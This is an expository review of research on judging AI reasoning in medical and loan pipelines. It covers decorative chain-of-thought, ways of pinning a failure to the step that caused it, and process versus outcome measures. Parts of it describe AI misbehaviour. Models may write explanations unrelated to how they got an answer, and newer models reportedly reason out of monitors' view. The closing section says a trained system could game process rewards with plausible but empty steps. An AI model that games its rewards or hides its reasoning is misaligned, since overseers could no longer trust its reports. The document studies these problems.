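A model can reach an answer in its internal computations and then write a plausible argument for it, so even a perfect grader of written steps may be grading text that had little to do with the answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, set out scales for scoring a model's medical responses in areas such as factual accuracy, diagnostic reasoning and safety. They call what they score "expressed" reasoning because a good score is not evidence of how the model arrived at its answer. They argue that researchers investigating that would have to change or remove evidence and observe whether the conclusion changes. They have not yet tested whether different raters using the rubric would give similar scores.

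Xu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 14 models, using multiple-choice medical questions that they edited by reversing a severity, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. In one question about prevention, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. For the 11 models whose reasoning they had saved, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

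Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in nearly all of them. It is more telling that the reasoning mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. A model could still have taken the detail into account and reached the same answer without mentioning it.

The researchers also altered the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a key word, and then let the model continue from there. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of its original level for 11 of the 14 models. This may mean that the models did not use their written steps. But they still had access to the question, so they may instead have detected the changes and solved the problem again, which is what a user would want. This second explanation is less likely because nine models did about as well, at the median, when they answered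 immediately as when they reasoned first, so the written steps do not seem to have contributed much.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer does not depend on it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what the answer did depend on. Their tests do not establish that the reasoning is unfaithful. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check a conclusion. But correcting a wrong step may not correct the answer, and even if all the steps are correct, they are weaker evidence that the model will get the next case right than they would be if the answer depended on them.

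Most of the models were small, and exam questions often require recall more than long calculation. A model is more likely to depend on the intermediate results it writes down when a calculation has many stages. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Steps that leave hard evidence

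Some steps leave a record that does not depend on the model's account. In the earlier example where the dosing system combined an old weight with an old creatinine, the log would contain the query, the dates of the two values, the calculator's inputs and the result. A program can compare the values with the chart, check their dates and repeat the calculation. If the model wrote that it had used the latest weight, a reviewer could see from the log that it had not.

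Logs also help catch the omissions that graders of written reasoning tend to miss. A program can easily check, in testing or during use, whether the system opened the medication list before it set the dose. In one of Fan and colleagues' trajectories, an agent accepted a user's claim without calling a tool to verify it. The reply might convince a reader, but the log shows that the agent never made the call.

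Other steps leave much less evidence in the log. When a model decides that a scan makes pneumonia unlikely, the log may show only that it opened the scan report. Likewise, opening the medication list doesn't prove that the model took the medicines into account. Evaluators can test whether it used the information by changing what the tool returns. For example, they could add erythromycin to the list of a patient who is due a full dose of edoxaban, run the case again and see whether the system halves the dose.

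## Finding the step that caused a failure

A failed trajectory can contain several wrong steps, and often only some of them affect the result. Suppose a lender declines anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 43%. An applicant earns $5,000 a month before tax, in two payslips of $2,500, and pays $1,900 a month on debts. Her ratio is 38%, so the system should approve her, but it does this instead:

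| Step | What the system does | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Extract debts | Reads a $40 card payment as $90, for a total of $1,950 | Wrong |
| 2. Extract pay | Reads $2,500 from the latest payslip | Right |
| 3. Work out monthly income | Treats the payslip as a full month's pay and records $2,500 | Wrong |
| 4. Calculate the ratio | 1,950 ÷ 2,500 = 78% | Right for its inputs |
| 5. Apply the limit | Declines the application | Right for its input |
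| 6. Write to the applicant | Tells her that debts take up 78% of her income | Repeats the error |

The first error is in step 1, but correcting it alone would lower the ratio to 76%, and the system would still decline the applicant. Correcting step 3 alone would lower the ratio to 39%, and the system would approve her. Step 3 is therefore the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The failure becomes visible only at step 6, when the applicant reads the letter and complains. If a developer corrected only the letter or the misread card payment, the system would still refuse the next applicant with two payslips a month.

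### The counterfactual test

To test whether step k is decisive, an investigator keeps steps 1 to k − 1 as they were, replaces step k with a correct step that the system could have taken at that point, and runs the rest again. If Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, τ is the original trajectory and τ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the trajectory after replacing a mistake at step k, the decisive error is:

k* = the smallest k for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵏ⁾) = 0

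This definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their version has a problem because the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that would make step 1 decisive in the loan example, since whoever corrected the card payment would also correct the monthly income. In *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the system itself rerun the later steps. If the system misreads the payslip again, correcting step 1 doesn't prevent the failure, and step 3 is decisive.

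The result of a rerun also depends partly on chance. Suppose the model misreads such payslips only six times in ten. A rerun from step 1 then succeeds four times in ten, whether or not anyone corrects the card payment. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failure to the earliest step at which some replacement leads to a success, so one lucky rerun could make step 1 appear responsible. A fairer test compares reruns from the same point with and without the correction.

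### Asking a judge to read the record

The simplest method, which requires no reruns, is to give an automated judge the task and the record of the failed run, sometimes with the correct answer, and have it identify the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test this method. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions that needed web searches or files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive steps. Before they discussed their labels, each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own.

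GPT-4o judged the records in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the error. The table averages results with and without access to the correct answer. The token counts, which measure how much text the model processed, are for the hand-built system.

| Procedure | Right step, automatically generated systems | Right step, hand-built system | Tokens per case |
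| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole record at once | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| One step at a time | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | none |

The 14% accuracy that later papers often cite as the starting point for this field is the average of the two figures for reading one step at a time. Random guessing gets 11.6% on the same measure. The automatically generated systems are easier partly because their records have at most ten steps, while those from the hand-built system can run to 130. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. Jin and colleagues report that always naming the first step gets 16% on the short records.

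Newer models do better with some of the same procedures, but not all. In *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), repeated halving with Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 37.5% of the 184 cases. Reading everything at once still found it in only 15 to 18%, depending on the model, though the answer was within one step of the labelled step about 46% of the time.

Judges may choose a step near the faulty one because the consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In its example from Who&When, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, then repeatedly fails to recover, and these failed attempts look more suspicious than the click. In the loan example, a ratio of 78% looks much stranger than an income of $2,500. Being one step off matters here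 because a developer who blamed step 4 would inspect a division that works correctly.

### Following errors through a graph

A dependency graph records which other steps' results each step used. In the loan example, it would link steps 1 and 3 to step 4, but not to each other.

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds such a graph from the log, using a developer's outline of the workflow if there is one. GPT-4o then scores each step from 1 to 5, taking into account the results that step received. If a step fails and one of the steps feeding it has also failed, the program treats the fault as inherited and traces it to the feeding step with the lowest score. If none of the steps feeding it failed, the program counts the failing step as a root cause.

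The researchers tested this on customer service, data analysis and document processing, in workflows that averaged four to six steps. The program identified the same root cause as experts 72% of the time. With the same judge and scoring rules but no graph, accuracy was 38%. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Setting up a new workflow takes 20 to 30 hours. After that, each case costs about two cents with a smaller judge, which lowered accuracy to 65%. On outside benchmarks for customer service and coding, accuracy was 52 to 61%.

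AgentEval looks for the source of a fault but does not test whether correcting it would have changed the result. If steps 1 and 3 both scored badly in the loan example, it would mark both as root causes, although only one mattered. Guo and colleagues found that 41% of wrong attributions came from cases where separate faults fed into the same later step, as the debts and income do at step 4.

DeFA, the method that Deng and colleagues developed, adds a judgment about whether correcting a step would have rescued the run. A language model links each step to the earlier results it used, lists suspicious steps, and traces where their errors came from and how later steps handled them. For long records, it works through one segment at a time with summaries of the others. A final call to the model compares the candidates and judges whether a correct alternative was available at each one and would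 have led to success. The model does not rerun the system with the correction, so this judgment is untested.

In one case, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, and reported five films instead of six at step 19. DeFA linked the three steps and correctly identified step 16 as the cause of the error.

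DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2, found the labelled step in 52.7% of all Who&When cases, the best current result. Pooling the 2025 results in the same way gives about 16% for reading one step at a time. DeFA makes an average of 8.7 model calls per case. The graph seems to account for much of its accuracy, which fell to 40.2% when the researchers hid the links between steps from the final call but kept the same candidates. DeFA found the labelled step in only 17.2% of the longest records, which have 33 to 130 steps.

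Some methods score far higher on errors that researchers planted than on natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 90.9% of planted errors in one benchmark but only 27.1% of natural errors in another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) helps to explain the gap. Like Zheng and colleagues, Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier on separate steps, and it picked out the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs from two systems. In one of these systems, planting an error also left the later steps without any written reasoning. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. A lender choosing a tool should therefore give more weight to results on natural failures, but none of the benchmarks described here uses loan or medical cases.

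### Replaying the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests steps by rerunning the system. The method needs the exact information the agent had before each step, tools that are safe to call again, and a rule for scoring the outcome. To test a step, it keeps the earlier steps, has the same model make the decision at that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and estimates the change in the failure rate, with a confidence interval.

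Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so even a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the *latest* step whose redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. If the loan system misreads payslips only sometimes, redrawing from step 1 or step 3 will correct the outcome for some applications, but redrawing from step 4 will correct none, so the rule selects step 3.

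However, redrawing can miss a model's most consistent faults. If the system misreads such payslips every time, redrawing step 3 will keep producing the same wrong income, and the method will find no effect. The investigator then has to insert the correct income, which Shah's software also allows.

The main drawback is the number of reruns, since every step tested needs its own set. Shah reports no accuracy on Who&When or any other set of real failures. The evidence comes from small artificial cases with a known answer, such as a three-step process in which the middle step decided the result. The method found that step, which is a useful check on the mathematics but provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a long clinical record.

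### Replacing one stage's output

To find which stage of a pipeline to repair, developers can replace one stage's output with the correct one and rerun the later steps. This requires a reference result for that stage and, if the later steps are deterministic, only one rerun per case. Yang and colleagues did this across a financial benchmark in the test described earlier, by supplying formulas and data.

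Guo and colleagues used a version of it to check AgentEval. In 30 failed cases, they replaced the output of the step AgentEval had identified as the cause with the reference output, then evaluated the later steps again. The results supported the attribution in 26 cases, and later steps' scores rose by an average of 2.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the better inputs influencing the judge. Even in the 26 supported cases, replacing a different step's output might have worked equally well.

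Replacement is most informative across many cases. A lender with 100 wrongly declined applications could insert the correct monthly income into each, rerun them all and count how many the system now approves. That count would show how much a better income step would help, even if chance affected some reruns. Automated judges are also more useful across many cases. Although Zhang and colleagues' judges usually named the wrong step, all three procedures correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system had caused the most failures.

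### When no single step is the cause

Suppose the loan system misreads the applicant's income and also attaches a stranger's default to her file, and either error alone is enough for a refusal. Correcting only one still results in a refusal, so the counterfactual test identifies neither error as decisive.

The opposite happened in the earlier dosing example, where an old weight and an old creatinine together put the patient in the full-dose band. Neither would have done so alone, so correcting either one would have prevented the failure. Under the definition, the cause of the failure is whichever value the system extracted first, although swapping the order would have made no difference to the patient.

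The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides responsibility for a failure among the errors. It adds the errors one at a time in every possible order, records how much each addition raises the chance of failure, and averages the results. If failure requires two errors, the one added second is assigned all the responsibility in that order, so each gets half on average. Shah's software gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial case of this kind, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

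Equal shares don't tell a developer what to repair, though, because two errors that are each sufficient also get half each:

| | Correct only the first | Correct only the second | Correct both | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either error is enough for failure | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Half each |
| Failure needs both errors | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Half each |

An investigator who suspects two errors should therefore report what happens after correcting each one alone and both together.

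Some failures contain no wrong step, as in the earlier examples of the borrower who lost a job and the lender with a badly set cutoff. If a step is missing, such as opening the medication list, the investigator has to decide where it should have gone and add it there.

People also disagree about what the system should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which probably produced more disagreement than asking for one decisive step would have. But agreement was also limited for *Seeing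 the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of natural failures whose annotators had to choose one step. Their first-round agreement was 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa.

In and colleagues argue that models do poorly on benchmarks such as Who&When mainly because the benchmarks require a single answer. Their models ranked suspicious steps much better than chance, but the scoring gives partial credit for a good ranking, so a high score doesn't show that a model can pick the one step a developer should fix. A shortlist may still be the more honest result when competent reviewers would choose different steps.

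### How many reruns are enough

Chance also limits what replay can establish. Suppose the loan system succeeds in 40% of reruns without a correction and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs this many reruns of each kind:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 94

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With ten reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.48 ÷ 10), or about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point difference.

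Testing all six steps of the loan trajectory in this way would take over 1,100 reruns, and more if the investigator allows for the extra false alarms from running six tests. Large effects take far fewer reruns to detect. If the system always fails without the correction and always succeeds with it, a handful is enough. Investigators can also test fewer steps. Zhu and colleagues compare the failed run with a successful run on the same task and concentrate on where the two diverge.

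### Real patients and borrowers

After a patient has bled, a hospital can rerun the software with the faulty step corrected to find out whether that would have changed the dose. It can't rerun the patient's treatment, so it needs evidence from other patients to estimate whether a different dose would have prevented the bleed.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 similar patients bleed at the dose she received and 20 would bleed at the correct one. If the wrong dose never prevents a bleed, it causes 10 of the 30, so the chance that it caused hers is about one in three. Rerunning the software can't determine whether she was one of the 10. Replay can also show that a borrower the lender wrongly declined would have been approved with the correct income, but nobody will observe whether she would have repaid that loan.

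Even the software part is harder to replay than in a test. The hospital needs the chart as it stood at the time, the exact instructions and the same version of the model. Shah notes that commercially hosted models can respond differently to identical inputs even at their least random setting, and so measures how often a replay reproduces the original action. The replay must also use simulated tools, because live ones might order a second dose or make a second payment. Simulated tools can return stored results, but only for requests the system made the first time. If the corrected run opens a different document, someone has to work out what that document contained at the time.

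When replay is impossible, the search can start from a user's complaint. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the error a user has pointed out back through the record, then uses a language model to judge which repairs would have resolved it. In the paper's example, a user objects that a network setting was 42, not 40. The agent had assumed 40 at step 5, reused it at step 12 and presented the resulting error at step 20, so the method identifies step 5 as the cause. It can also identify a missing action as a cause.

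In 50 real telecommunications cases, the method found at least one true cause 47% of the time, but on average only about 20% of the steps it blamed in a case were correct. That may be accurate enough to suggest where a human investigator could look, but not to establish fault, and legal responsibility is a separate question. Relying on complaints also skews which failures get investigated. An applicant may object when a lender understates her income, but she has little reason to report that it missed one of her debts.

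## Whether good steps go with good outcomes

Developers who fix a faulty step expect better results. If "results" means the system's final answers, they can sometimes tell from the pipeline alone whether the fix will help. For example, a dosing system that carries out every required step correctly must arrive at the dose its rules call for. But only evidence from patients can show whether they do better on that dose. Even when patient outcomes are set aside, it is risky to infer from a correct answer that the system's steps were sound.

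### Right answers without the right evidence

Geneticists have to weigh findings from many papers to determine whether a faulty gene causes a disease. ClinGen, an organisation that curates such evidence, has a standard procedure for this. It sorts laboratory evidence into six categories, one of which covers whether restoring the gene's function reverses the disease. ClinGen's experts rate the link between the gene and the disease on a scale from "definitive" down to "no known disease relationship".

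Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained a supervisor agent to do this work. The supervisor reads the abstracts, decides which of six specialist agents to send to which paper, and gives a verdict based on their reports. The researchers, most of them at the University of Edinburgh, trained one version with an outcome reward that depended only on how close its verdict was to the experts'. For another version, half of the reward depended on whether the supervisor sent the right specialists to the right papers. They then compared the verdicts and the evidence found with ClinGen's records for 220 gene–disease pairs:

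| Supervisor | Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Verdict accuracy | 0.314 | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| | Evidence F1 | 0.353 | 0.184 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-4B | Verdict accuracy | 0.195 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| | Evidence F1 | 0.417 | 0.392 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict accuracy | 0.218 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| | Evidence F1 | 0.469 | 0.396 | 0.542 |

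Training on outcomes alone made the verdicts far more accurate but left the evidence worse than before training. With the 4B model, the supervisor trained this way called exactly the right set of specialists in 8.2% of cases, compared with 45.5% when the reward covered both verdicts and evidence. The paper's abstract gives a verdict accuracy of 0.750 for the 4B system with both rewards, but that figure comes from a variant in which the researchers had also trained the specialists.

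Better evidence did little to make the verdicts more accurate. Lee and colleagues report that adding the process reward raised accuracy in four of six comparisons, including some with a single agent. The largest gain was about seven cases out of 220, and in one comparison accuracy fell by eight cases. One reason may be that ClinGen's verdicts also depend on genetic evidence, which the study left out, so even a perfect reading of the laboratory evidence would not settle the verdict. A supervisor trained on outcomes could do well by learning which verdicts are common. Geneticists still need the evidence, because they have to revise the verdict when new papers appear and can't do that from the label alone.

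A more widely quoted example concerns rheumatoid arthritis. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in research, mentions a model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. Both figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), but that study is much weaker than the quotation suggests.

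The researchers collected records from 160 patients at an Indian hospital. 85% of them had rheumatoid arthritis, so a program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have been right about 85% of the time. Specialists assessed the models' explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. In each of four set-ups, GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of these patients correctly but gave a fully correct explanation for only two to four.

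The prompt that asked the models for an explanation also supplied a diagnosis, so they were justifying an answer they already had. In one published example, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited the patient's "prior diagnosis" of rheumatoid arthritis as support, apparently because the record included the doctor's final diagnosis. It also counted pain that got worse with activity and better with rest as evidence for the disease, although its instructions described the opposite pattern. The example doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on these errors.

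In a larger follow-up, *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*, the same group (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 50 new cases and had three rheumatologists assess the explanations. The most accurate model, DeepSeek R1, reached 82% in a dataset where 84% of patients had the disease, so it may have done no better than a program that always diagnosed the disease. It justified 28 of the 50 diagnoses correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less accurate but justified 36 correctly, and QwQ justified six. This is better evidence that accuracy and sound explanation don't always go together, though all six models are now old.

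### Better care without clearly better health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. Its AI Consult tool runs in the background as clinicians type their notes. At each stage of the visit, from vital signs to treatment, GPT-4o checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can disregard the advice.

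*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of the outcome data was missing. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

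In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

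The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; at one, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

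The trial therefore leaves open whether the tool helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but their best estimate was about five fewer. Clinicians also fully followed the tool's advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts the panel examined, and partly followed it in another 57.3%, although the panel judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

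The notes may also have improved more than the care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the notes that the panel later rated. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific actions. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the AI group received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotics), compared with 46% of the other group. These subgroups were small. The tool did lower spending on antibiotics by about $0.15 per patient.

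Some benefits would also have taken longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Penda clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credited the tool with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the child had gone home undiagnosed, a call two weeks later might not have revealed any problem. A trial can miss the value of a correct step in this way, though one case can't show how often that happens.

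### What a stand-in for an outcome must satisfy

A clearer warning comes from heart medicine. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice in the late 1980s. Researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and used a heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, who were then randomly assigned to receive either an active drug or a placebo.

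Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebo (3.0%). Every patient in this comparison had already passed the intermediate check, because the drugs had suppressed their extra beats.

A *surrogate* is an intermediate measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Surrogates are attractive because trials that use them need fewer patients and less time (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*). But a measure that predicts the outcome can still be a bad surrogate. According to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, the treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome.

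Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, made the idea precise. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Two conditions are central:

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition is that the surrogate must help predict the outcome, as extra heartbeats did. The second is that once a patient's surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment the patient had must not improve the prediction. Extra heartbeats seem to have failed the second condition for encainide and flecainide, because the drugs harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

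For a decision-support system, Z is whether the clinic uses the system, S is the system's step score and T is what happens to the patient. The second condition fails if the system also affects patients in a way that the score doesn't measure. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so other patients may have waited longer. In the randomised trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Staff might also stop checking things that the system doesn't cover.

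Even these conditions are not enough. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when they hold, an effect on the outcome implies an effect on the surrogate, but not vice versa.

A dosing example shows how this can happen. Suppose 2% of patients on the right dose of a blood thinner have a serious event. The rate is 4% for patients on too low a dose, because of clots, and also 4% for those on too high a dose, because of bleeding. Suppose also that the system affects patients only through the dose. A new system that turns 100 underdoses into 100 overdoses changes the surrogate, and both conditions hold, but the expected number of serious events stays the same. Scoring doses as right or wrong would avoid the problem here, but only because the two errors happen to be equally dangerous.

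The best support for a surrogate measure is a series of trials in which changes in the measure correctly predicted changes in the outcome. Penda's studies don't provide this for AI step scores, since the effect on patients is still uncertain. A score may also be informative for one step and useless for another. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was red and 33.6% where it was green. For the ordering of tests, the error rate was almost the same whether the signal was red (29.4%) or green (30.7%).

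Some steps need no new trial because earlier research has linked them to outcomes. For example, trials have shown that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack. A system that recommends it to more eligible patients will probably prevent deaths, if doctors follow the recommendation and the system does no harm elsewhere.

### How many cases each measure needs

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, used heart attack treatment to show that comparing the use of proven treatments can reveal a difference in quality much faster than comparing deaths. They imagined two hospitals with identical patients. One used none of the proven treatments, and 30% of its patients died. The other used them in 31% of the possible cases, which would lower its death rate to 25%. Detecting the difference from deaths would take about 1,350 patients at each hospital, or three years of admissions,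 while detecting it from treatments given would take 27 patients at each. If the death rates were 30% and 29%, comparing deaths would take 73 years of data and comparing treatments would take four months.

Penda's figures allow a similar calculation for an AI tool. The formula used earlier for reruns also gives the number of visits needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

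n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Korom and colleagues report a 12.7% relative reduction in treatment errors, equal to one fewer error for every 13.9 visits. Together, these imply error rates of about 56.6% without the tool and 49.4% with it. The process measure therefore needs:

7.84 × (0.566 × 0.434 + 0.494 × 0.506) ÷ 0.072² ≈ 750

For patients not feeling better, the calculation is:

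7.84 × (0.043 × 0.957 + 0.038 × 0.962) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 24,400

The outcome measure needs more than 30 times as many visits. If only 40% of patients answer the follow-up call, as in that study, the clinics would need about 61,000 visits in each group. Both figures rise because patients of the same clinician tend to be similar. The randomised trial allowed for this by multiplying its sample size by 1.5. With the same multiplier, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients in total, over three times as many as the trial enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues report that using deaths and hospital admissions as outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

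Even with a smaller sample, the process measure takes a lot of physician time, because a physician has to read each set of notes. Agreement between two physicians rating the same visit was also low (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the step), so many individual ratings were probably wrong even if the averages were useful.

### Outcomes that mislead or never appear

Collecting more outcome data doesn't help if worse care can improve the outcome being measured. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients whom clinicians had given inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that judged its success by how few patients sought care elsewhere would have a reason to prescribe unnecessary drugs.

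Bad luck can also make a single outcome misleading, as with the earlier borrower who lost a job. In a randomised trial with thousands of cases, such events tend to balance out between the groups.

Outcomes are harder to measure for lenders than for hospitals. A hospital can follow up a patient whether or not the system recommended treatment, but a declined applicant has no loan to repay, so a lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applications and 35 of those borrowers default, a recorded default rate of 5%. If it had approved everyone, the rate would have been between 3.5% (if all 300 declined applicants repaid) and 33.5% (if they all defaulted), and its repayment records can't narrow that range.

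This makes outcome-based evaluation one-sided. If the loan pipeline overstates incomes, some borrowers who should not have received a loan will default, and the lender will eventually notice. If the pipeline reads two-week payslips as monthly ones and wrongly declines 40 good applicants, the default rate may not change. Someone who rereads the payslips in a sample of declined files can find that error in a day.

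Lenders can recover some of the missing information about declined applicants. The most direct way is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff and see how many repay, though the lender has to bear the extra defaults. It can also look up how declined applicants did with other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and many applicants will not have found another loan. Or it can assume that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar figures, which is doubtful if loan officers turned people down for reasons missing from the data.

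### Judging by steps first or by outcomes first

The case for putting process first is long established in health care. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) argued for it in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) describes process measures as direct measures of quality and as more sensitive than outcome measures to differences in it. As Donabedian had noted, process measures also indicate what to fix, which a high death rate does not.

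People who put outcomes first reply that process measures cover only what somebody thought to list. A death rate also reflects the skill of the cardiac arrest team, as Mant and Hicks acknowledge, and would reveal a harmful side effect that no checklist mentions. Before the arrhythmia trial, a checklist for heart attack patients could reasonably have included suppressing extra heartbeats, and hospitals that scored well on it would have caused some patients' deaths.

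Supporters of process evaluation respond that evaluators should score only steps with independent evidence behind them. Mant and Hicks consider it inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it leads to better outcomes. This rule settles much of the dispute for steps such as prescribing a proven drug or copying a lab value correctly, but it leaves few steps to score in open-ended diagnosis. For example, nobody has shown that a fuller list of possible conditions improves patients' health by a predictable amount. Evaluators of open-ended diagnosis still need outcomes to test the standard they use to judge steps.

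A more serious objection is that step scores can lose their meaning once people or systems have a reason to raise them (Goodhart's law). The risk is greatest when the people or systems being scored also produce the evidence. At Penda, clinicians wrote the notes that graders later read. Over the 2025 study, the share of AI-group visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes, but some may have learned to write what the tool checked for.

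Physicians also rated these clinicians' visits as better, so the improvement did not appear only in the tool's own signals. However, GPT-4.1's grading of the notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since a language model had already checked the notes during the visit. Inconsistent physician ratings could also explain part of it, because random rating errors make two groups look more alike.

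Developers can prevent some kinds of gaming when they design a score. A supervisor in Lee and colleagues' system could find all the evidence by sending every specialist to every paper, but their process reward penalizes needless calls. The same reward ignores whether the supervisor uses the specialists' reports, so the supervisor could get a perfect score for its calls and then guess the verdict. Trained graders leave more room for gaming. The process reward model trained on MedPRMBench gave nearly the same labels when researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one, so a system rewarded by it might learn to write plausible steps without using the patient's details.

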